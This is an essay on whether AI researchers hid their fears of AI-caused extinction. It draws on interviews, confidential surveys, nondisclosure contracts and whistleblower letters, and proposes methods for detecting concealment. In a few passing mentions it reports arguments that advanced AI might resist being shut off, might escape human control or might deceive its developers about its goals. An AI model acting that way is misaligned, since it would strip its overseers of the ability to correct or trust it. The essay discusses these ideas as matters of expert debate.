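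Critics suspected that the signatories had overstated their fears. The day after the statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Richards and colleagues similarly reasoned that because most AI researchers would not want governments to outlaw the chips AI needs, they must at some level regard extinction as a remote possibility.

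People's conduct is an unreliable guide to their beliefs about the risk. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though both thought the danger serious. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said they were carrying on because a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Someone who privately puts the risk at 20% may also stay because the work pays well or because they hope to make the technology safer.

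Comparing statements over time is more informative about what people feel able to say. No leader from Meta signed in 2023, but Meta AI's chief scientist signed in 2026. That could reflect a change in staff, in opinion or in what the company would tolerate. AI had also become far more capable by then, so many people had new evidence as well as more peers speaking out. Anonymous surveys of researchers can help separate these explanations.

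Sceptics could speak freely in public during these years. They wrote in *Nature* and *Scientific American*, and one of them advised the president. They may have been less comfortable speaking inside an AI company whose leaders had signed a warning. The list of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* does not show why other employees did not sign. They may have thought the danger exaggerated, wanted stronger action, feared their employer's reaction or never opened the email.

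## Interviews, recollections and fieldwork: who says they held back

Much of what researchers know about their colleagues' opinions comes from conversations that nobody wrote down. Some people have since described those conversations, and others have shared their views in private interviews. This testimony fills gaps in the published record, but it comes from small and unrepresentative groups, and the people who recall the most scorn are often those whose forecasts now look best.

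### Shane Legg and the "lunatic fringe"

The best-known account of the stigma comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In February 2022 he told *DeepMind: The Podcast* that ten or twelve years earlier "the whole notion of AGI was lunatic fringe". He said people in the field had rolled their eyes and walked away from him several times, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

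Legg said this nine months before the release of ChatGPT, so he wasn't adjusting the story to fit the excitement that followed. But DeepMind was already famous, and he was speaking on its own podcast. He explained the eye-rolling by saying that there had been only "little bits of progress" and that powerful AGI seemed very far away, so people may have rolled their eyes because they sincerely thought the claims were silly.

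Legg also does not describe losing a post, a grant or a publication. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a notable prize. He was open about his views. In a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. At DeepMind he would raise AGI and its risks with job applicants because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how comfortable they were with it. His account is therefore good evidence of other people's contempt, but not of self-censorship. Evidence of self-censorship would need to come from someone who shared his opinion, saw how people treated him and kept quiet.

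His interviews may have created some pressure in the other direction, since an applicant who thought AGI was nonsense had a reason to hide it or work elsewhere. By 2023, an internal AGI group that Legg started had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of DeepMind's staff.

Legg's later retellings show how a memory can change over time. In 2022 he said he had always put the even-odds date "somewhere around 2030-ish". A year later he told TIME that it was 2028 and had been for more than two decades, which matches what he said in 2011. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still expected "minimal AGI" by about 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. He thought it would take longer for AI to match the most extraordinary human achievements. The date has hardly moved, but Legg has made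 the definition more precise, which leaves some room to judge the old forecast favorably. The host's introduction praised him for having talked about AGI when it was the "lunatic fringe".

People tend to remember having expected whatever later happened. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone whose unpopular forecast now looks good may similarly remember more opposition than there was. Journalists make the problem worse by seeking out people who turned out to be right and rarely profiling researchers who were mocked for forecasts that failed, such as human-level AI by 2000.

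### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both "thought I was pretty crazy" for his forecast. In 2023 both abruptly changed their minds and began to predict human-level AI within five to twenty years. Neither says he had privately agreed with Legg all along. If they had, they would be the most important known case of self-censorship in the field.

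Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. He said technical evidence had changed his mind. He had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but the performance of large language models made him suspect that digital systems already learned in a better way, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. He did say that he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, but this was concern for his employer's interests, and he did not say he had feared ridicule.

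Bengio has said in essays and interviews since 2023 that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but had not taken them seriously enough, because human-level AI seemed distant and he wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT, he said, he could no longer put the subject aside. Even an anonymous survey in 2020 would probably have recorded him as unconcerned, because he had avoided the conclusion himself and so had no concern to hide from colleagues.

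Both accounts come from memory, and a scientist who changes his mind late may prefer to blame a lack of evidence. Bengio's admission is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering. Still, the two men are poor test cases for fear of colleagues' disapproval, because they had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had less to lose than almost anyone in AI. Stigma could also have affected them without their noticing, as in Price's reputation trap.

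### What researchers told Vael Gates in 2022

Interviews with less famous researchers avoid some of these problems, especially if they took place before public opinion shifted. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates randomly selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students, which makes this a good group for learning whether stigma silences people with insecure careers.

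Gates (2022) explained in a talk at Stanford that the invitation was about the benefits and risks of AI in general, and left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. Once the interview began, Gates asked when AI might be able to do a chief executive's job, then presented two arguments. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The instrumental incentives argument, a version of instrumental convergence, is that such systems will have dangerous reasons to avoid being shut off or limited.

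| Argument | Gave a view | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 | 58 | At least 18 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 | At least 15 |

More than half accepted each argument at least once, at a time when 59% had never heard of "AI alignment". Many researchers who had never taken part in the debate therefore found its central arguments reasonable when someone explained them. They were not necessarily worried, since someone can accept that a machine would be dangerous but expect it to be too far off to worry about. Of the 73 who said at some point that advanced AI would arrive, 40% thought it would take between 50 and 200 years, and 18% thought longer.

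The overlap in the last column shows that some of these opinions were unsettled. Gates often argued back. When people doubted that machines could match human creativity, for example, Gates replied that evolution had produced humans. Arguing back let people think aloud, but it may also have led some to agree out of politeness with an interviewer who was plainly worried about the risk and believed more people should work on it. Of the 58 people Gates asked whether they had changed their minds on anything, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unpersuaded or annoyed.

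Researchers also said what they would change about their colleagues' opinions. The team classified answers from 41 people, some of whom gave more than one. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, 13 wanted them to have better opinions about AGI, and 13 said that AI was overhyped. If many researchers each wish that the others cared more, this could be pluralistic ignorance. But "ethics or safety" included fairness and privacy, which researchers could already discuss without embarrassment, and asking people what they would change invites complaints. Gates did not routinely ask whether people had ever hidden an opinion.

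The interviews gave more evidence of indifference than of fear. Most interviewees had never thought about the world 50 years ahead, and Gates noted that nobody has much incentive to. Those who did not want to work on alignment mostly said they had other priorities, somebody else was better placed, or they wanted to see the problem in current systems first. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them needed to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive. When Gates's team wrote again five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Only 12 had done anything new at work, and none of them was among the 13 who had been potentially interested. Ordinary career incentives explain this pattern well, since a doctoral student with a thesis to finish has little time for a new field even if it carries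 no stigma.

Some of the researchers' comments hint at boundary-work. They commonly complained to Gates about the public's fear of AI and insisted that this was "not a Terminator situation". Researchers who say this may avoid saying anything that sounds like the film, or may simply think the film is misleading. Most were relaxed about sharing what they had said. Of the 82 who replied to the later email, 72 agreed to let Gates publish an anonymised transcript, though a promise of anonymity would reassure any who feared their colleagues.

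Gates acknowledged that the response rate was very low and that this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Gates also disclosed that one person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the classification, and that nobody checked all of it. The figures are therefore rough. The study is still especially useful because the interviews took place before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. It shows that many researchers were then willing to accept the arguments in private, but without public statements by the same people, we can't tell whether any of them had been holding back in public.

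### Laboratory and academic researchers in 2025

By 2025 researchers had heard far more about these risks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that improves AI. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

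Almost everyone was willing to discuss an intelligence explosion, an idea the AAAI panel had treated with scepticism in 2009. One research scientist at a leading company defended the word "singularity" but acknowledged that "it is mocked". This is direct evidence that some ridicule persisted into 2025, though the scientist did not say who mocked it. Only two participants, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student, disliked the term "intelligence explosion". They may have found it embarrassing or just inaccurate.

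Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The two groups differed more over how fast progress would be once AI could do the research than over whether automation was a leading risk. Only five participants did not name automation as a leading risk, so at least four of the nine academics must have named it.

Stigma is only one possible reason for this split. Company researchers may have seen unreleased systems that academics have not. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain value from it. Social pressure may also differ, with academics teased more for talk of the singularity and company researchers told they haven't been paying attention if they doubt it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to follow the same people as they moved between universities and companies.

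The way Field and colleagues recruited participants also limits what the study can show about silence. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Of those who agreed, seven were found through searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Anyone who has published a paper on an intelligence explosion has already overcome any embarrassment about the subject, and people who avoided it were unlikely to be included.

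### Nate Soares on speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people worried about AI have overestimated the risks of saying so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of the belief and come to see it as embarrassing too, whereas they respond well to someone who states the danger plainly. He wrote this shortly before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

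Soares described a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years. If Soares remembers this accurately, the experts were censoring themselves for a listener who was already more alarmed than they were willing to sound.

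His main evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time to read it. People they reached through friends of friends, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, were also mostly enthusiastic.

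This is weak evidence about how general audiences react. The two men chose whom to approach, often through personal connections, and they tried to keep a table of every attempt but gave up. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Nobody sent a more cautious book to similar readers for comparison, and those readers might have liked it just as much. An experiment could test this by randomly giving legislators' staff either a blunt or a mild version of the same briefing, then measuring how seriously they took it and whether they wanted another meeting.

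Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought its modest reporting requirements did not sound like a response to a deadly threat. He admitted that the outcome could not show which of them was right. The friend was impressed by the praise for the book but pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have been wise in 2023.

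Some readers also objected to the advice itself. One agreed that people should not seem ashamed of their views, but found it annoying when speakers treat a disputed claim as obvious, because this makes it awkward to disagree. This awkwardness is a milder form of the pressure Soares wanted to remove. He replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they do not.

Several members of Congress praised the book in private but not in public. This looks like preference falsification, but the praise might have been politeness, since politicians often say kind things to authors and publicly endorsing a book is riskier than complimenting it.

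### Pressure inside the AI safety community

People can also face pressure to sound worried, or to sound worried in the approved way. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of what they called the AI safety epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the team was investigating the community's "epistemic culture", or how its members come to believe what they do.

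Ahmed and colleagues began with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. In such a career, one community supplies the ideas, friends and professional advice, and may also supply the money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and members before his exchange went bankrupt. A member who comes to doubt that AI is dangerous could therefore lose friends, professional advice and funding.

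Their study describes how the community sustains itself and spreads its ideas. It was not designed to count members who kept doubts to themselves, and people in many academic disciplines also train, fund and befriend one another. This community may differ in how much outside criticism reaches it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One is anonymous peer review, which lets a junior researcher criticise a senior one without being named.

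Insiders have complained about deference. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who worked on AI risk, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that the classic arguments for it had received too little scrutiny given their influence. A newcomer might reasonably assume that somebody had already checked them. If everyone assumes this, an argument can gain many supporters with little criticism, even if nobody is afraid to criticize it.

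In his essay, Soares wrote that he doubted "most anyone" who had studied the subject thought the danger was really small. Readers objected in the comments that he had overlooked informed sceptics, and one named Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had put his p(doom) at about 1%. Soares replied that he had worded the claim to allow for exceptions. Readers could correct him openly and politely, which counts against the idea that the forum suppresses all dissent, though the one who named Pope called him one of the "most notorious" sceptics.

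Sceptics have sometimes received money as well. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its thinking about AI, and gave Pope one of two $50,000 first prizes for an essay attacking a common argument that AI could suddenly escape human control. A second prize went to an essay that put the chance that AI would by default deceive its developers about its goals at below 1%. We cannot infer from a one-off prize whether a sceptical employee of a safety organisation could keep making such arguments for ten years.

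People with more pessimistic views also describe pressure. Soares thought some members of the forum LessWrong who lean towards a 90% chance of catastrophe give "wobbly" answers to avoid looking overconfident to those who say 25%. Others had told him he was an idealist who ignored the trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. In December 2022 Katja Grace complained that people worried about AI had given little thought to slowing it down, and that many dismissed the idea as hopeless or extreme. By July 2026 even Anthropic's chief executive was willing to sign a request for the tools to slow AI down.

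Some activists want to put moral pressure on developers. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on its employees as well as its managers to stop. An appeal to conscience like this becomes a stigma when people shun employees whatever they say or do at work, as some people shun tobacco company employees. Supporters of such a stigma could argue that it would make recruiting harder for companies, and that building something deadly deserves disapproval. But it would also give company researchers a reason to avoid critics, including interviewers such as Field, and outsiders would then learn less about what those researchers believe.

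### Employers and contracts

Employers can silence people who have no fear of ridicule. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that the Microsoft co-founder published an essay in August 2026 calling for new taxes and bans to address AI's dangers. According to Tech Brew, he said in interviews published with the essay that technology executives were "very worried" in private but played this down in public. Gates knows many such executives and may well be right, but his account is second-hand. An executive who has to reassure investors and customers also has a commercial reason to sound calm, even if every colleague would sympathise.

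Contracts are better evidence of pressure to keep quiet than impressions of a field's mood. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade any mention of its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

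Such a contract could hide a great deal, but it and stigma suppress different kinds of speech. A former employee who had signed could not criticise OpenAI, but could still say that AI might kill everyone, provided that this did not amount to an attack on the company. A researcher affected by stigma might happily complain about a former employer and be too embarrassed to mention extinction.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories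 were not yet regulated.

Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently feared some consequence of signing openly, more likely from their employer than the scorn of other scientists, because the letter was about how companies treat their staff and Hinton and Bengio had endorsed it. Jacob Coxon, likewise, attacked Anthropic's conduct only once he was leaving.

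California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally protects some of these employees. It covers staff of leading AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company. The law does not cover staff without these responsibilities, and it does not protect anyone who tells a journalist that the company understates or overstates the danger.

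## Surveys: what researchers say when their names are not attached

Researchers who hide their worries to avoid looking foolish should express more worry in confidential surveys than in public. There are several large surveys of AI researchers, and their results conflict less than the disputes over them suggest. But the surveys are hard to use as a test of concealment, because most AI researchers have never said anything public about extinction to compare with their survey answers.

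### What AI Impacts asked

Katja Grace has led four surveys for AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone who had published at one of six leading venues and whose address they could find, and 2,778 took part.

Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone was also asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

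| What the question was about | Median probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar, at any time | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar | 10% |
| An extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The team had assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s that people often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a general one that includes it. Mentioning a cause may have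 had that effect here.

The dates depended even more on wording. Respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When asked instead about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, they gave even odds by 2116, although the two descriptions mean almost the same thing.

Some critics suspect that respondents who answer 5% mean something far smaller. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues showed one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace pointed out that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents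 who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

This deals with the idea that people were rounding up tiny numbers. But people who have never considered a question may also write "5%" to mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out". Grace treats the figures as rough estimates and concedes that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind, since some mentioned other disasters in their written comments. She thinks the survey is mainly useful for refuting the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

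### Refusals and response rates

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually be built. He thought almost any answers to those could be used to support alarming conclusions, and he wanted funders to pay for careful analysis of each risk instead.

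Only one of the four questions in the table makes the assumption he objects to, and the medians for the other three were no lower. But none of the four asked respondents how the disaster would happen. One gave loss of control as the cause, and the others gave no mechanism. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it for a similar reason, calling the questions "baseless speculation".

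Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and are more eager to be heard. That might make the answers less wise, but it would make them more useful for studying stigma, because junior researchers have the most to lose by speaking openly. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

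The more serious problem is that about 85% of the people invited did not respond. Half of the respondents, roughly 1,400 people or 7% of those invited, gave a probability of 5% or more. If everyone else invited had put the risk near zero, the median for the whole group would be near zero too.

Grace thinks a bias that large is very unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering, most of them probably before seeing any mention of extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm about it.

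This does not show how many sceptics, like Dietterich, declined to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to say why, but only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of others. The team also found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so some of the response bias lowers the overall estimate.

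Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, because some of AI Impacts' money came from backers of effective altruism who had supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace replied that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents $50 each, in order to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Some of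 the categories are shown here.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| AI progress slowing down | 1.0% |

The 3.4% for existential risk, about 126 people, depends partly on how the team divided the subject. The team had separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer filed under safety was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready". Together with existential risk, the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted twice.

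Combining related answers in the same way also raises the count for ordinary worries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. On a generous count, then, researchers named bad uses of AI about twice as often as anything resembling a loss of control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found researchers' concerns far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

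Some respondents explicitly distanced themselves from the subject. One worried about how people use much more "stupid" AI but was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Researchers say similar things in public, where they may be protecting their field's reputation, but these answers were anonymous, so the respondents probably meant them. The share who named existential risk was also about the same in universities and in industry, so there is no sign that employers influenced this answer much.

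Grace and the UCL team have each criticised the other's survey. Grace gives response rates of 15% for her AI Impacts survey and 4% for UCL's, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). Grace's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the closer comparison. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. AI Impacts had about twice UCL's response rate on the first measure and a larger lead on the second, but UCL offered no payment.

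The two teams also surveyed different groups. UCL drew its names from people who had written papers on a preprint server, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, who are probably closer to what most readers think of as "AI researchers".

### How 5% and 3% can both be right

The two surveys are compatible, although newspaper readers could easily think one refutes the other. The 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, while the 3% from UCL is a share of people. A researcher might put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance that fake videos will disrupt an election within a few years at 90%. She would answer 5% when AI Impacts asks about extinction, and fake videos when UCL asks for her one greatest worry. A hundred researchers like her would produce a median of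 5% in the first survey and no mention of extinction in the second.

Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% might still name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad. The UCL result is therefore good evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of how likely they think extinction is.

The surveys' results are consistent where they overlap. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In UCL's survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

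### Smaller polls and selected groups

Other polls show that worry, scepticism about AGI and support for AI research can coexist. In a 2025 AAAI poll of 475 people, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed the idea that AGI research should stop until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Some of Field's respondents likewise were concerned about catastrophic risks but believed that AGI was too distant to worry about.

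Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists who work on AI and grouped them by how they saw its risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high. A scientist in this group could give an upbeat talk and then express worry in a survey without hiding anything in either. Researchers who expect AGI also do not necessarily fear it. According to Tech Brew (2025), respondents to UCL's survey who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

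Alarming figures sometimes refer to events much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the panel's. Its 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused. An expert could therefore agree with all 18 estimates and still think extinction almost impossible.

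Who is surveyed matters as much as how the questions are worded. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk, described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, answered a survey about AGI and its dangers. One critic complained that such summits invite people partly because they share certain ideas, give them memos advocating those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the leaders agree. The answers can show the views of prominent people in that movement, but not those of AI researchers in general. Anyone who hid an opinion at such an event was more likely to be hiding doubt about the risk than worry about it.

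Support for slower development may also be growing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% wanted slower progress over the next five years and slightly more wanted faster progress. The two figures show a change of opinion only if the samples and questions were similar. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a slightly slower pace with people who want a ban.

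### Did private opinion change when the public debate did?

In Kuran's model, when people stop concealing their views, their public statements change much more than their confidential answers. The AI Impacts surveys roughly fit this pattern. In 2016, the year of the sceptical AI100 report and of Etzioni's poll, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. By the autumn of 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading companies had signed a statement about extinction, and the median was still 5%. Other answers did change. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to about 70%.

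Concealment is only one possible reason for the steady median. A few dozen famous people account for much of the change in public statements, and the most famous of them, Hinton and Bengio, say they changed their minds. Most of the people who answered the surveys made no public statement in either year. A median can also stay at a round number like 5% while opinions around it shift.

Researchers' survey answers could also differ from their public statements without those statements being false. Someone who privately puts the risk at 5% can honestly call it unlikely, as the AAAI panel did in 2009. The early surveys therefore show that many researchers did not mention a risk in public, which is a weaker finding than that they privately feared it and publicly denied it.

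Since 2023 the most prominent people in the debate have, if anything, sounded more worried than the average survey respondent. The UCL team wrote, in a passage quoted by Tech Brew, that the wide range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". That could happen even if nobody hid an opinion, because reporters seldom call a researcher whose main worry is biased data.

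### How to detect concealment directly

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He had worked at two leading companies and may be right, but nobody else can check what he heard. Researchers in other fields have developed ways to study this kind of gap between public and private statements that do not depend on one person's account.

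A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without any of them having to reveal it. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "peer review is too slow". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could plausibly cause human extinction". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of the second group must agree with the sensitive statement. If only 30% of similar people agree when asked directly, around 10% are hiding their opinion.

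Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*. In January 2015, 86% of Russians in their survey said directly that they approved of Vladimir Putin, while the estimate from the lists was about 80%. Some of the gap may come from the method itself, because people can undercount when a list gets longer.

List experiments also need large samples, because the harmless statements add noise. If individual counts vary with a standard deviation of 1, even a survey with 4,260 respondents, as many as UCL analysed, would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. It could detect hidden worry in a tenth of the field, but not in 3%.

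A simpler design is to assign people at random to answer either anonymously or under their own names. The groups would otherwise be alike, so any difference between their answers would come from being identified. Survey organisers could also tell some people that only colleagues in their field would see their answers, and others that only their employer would. Stigma would be the likelier cause if people softened their answers mainly for colleagues, and ordinary incentives if they did so mainly for employers. The organisers of the next statement like *Pacing the Frontier* could run a version of this by offering a random half of the employees they approach the option of signing anonymously.

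Even a promise of confidentiality does not guarantee honest answers. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct. They told some participants that honest answers would increase a donation to charity, and used a scoring rule designed to make this true. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without this incentive.

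To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. At least one survey of AI researchers has done this. In the spring of 2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people, mostly researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports that 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The view was therefore already common among respondents several months before ChatGPT was released.

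Respondents also misjudged one another's views. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was 47%. They had apparently mistaken an enthusiastic minority's opinion for the field's. The mistakes that the team highlighted were mostly about research methods, so the survey is better evidence that researchers can misread their field than that they hid fears about AI.

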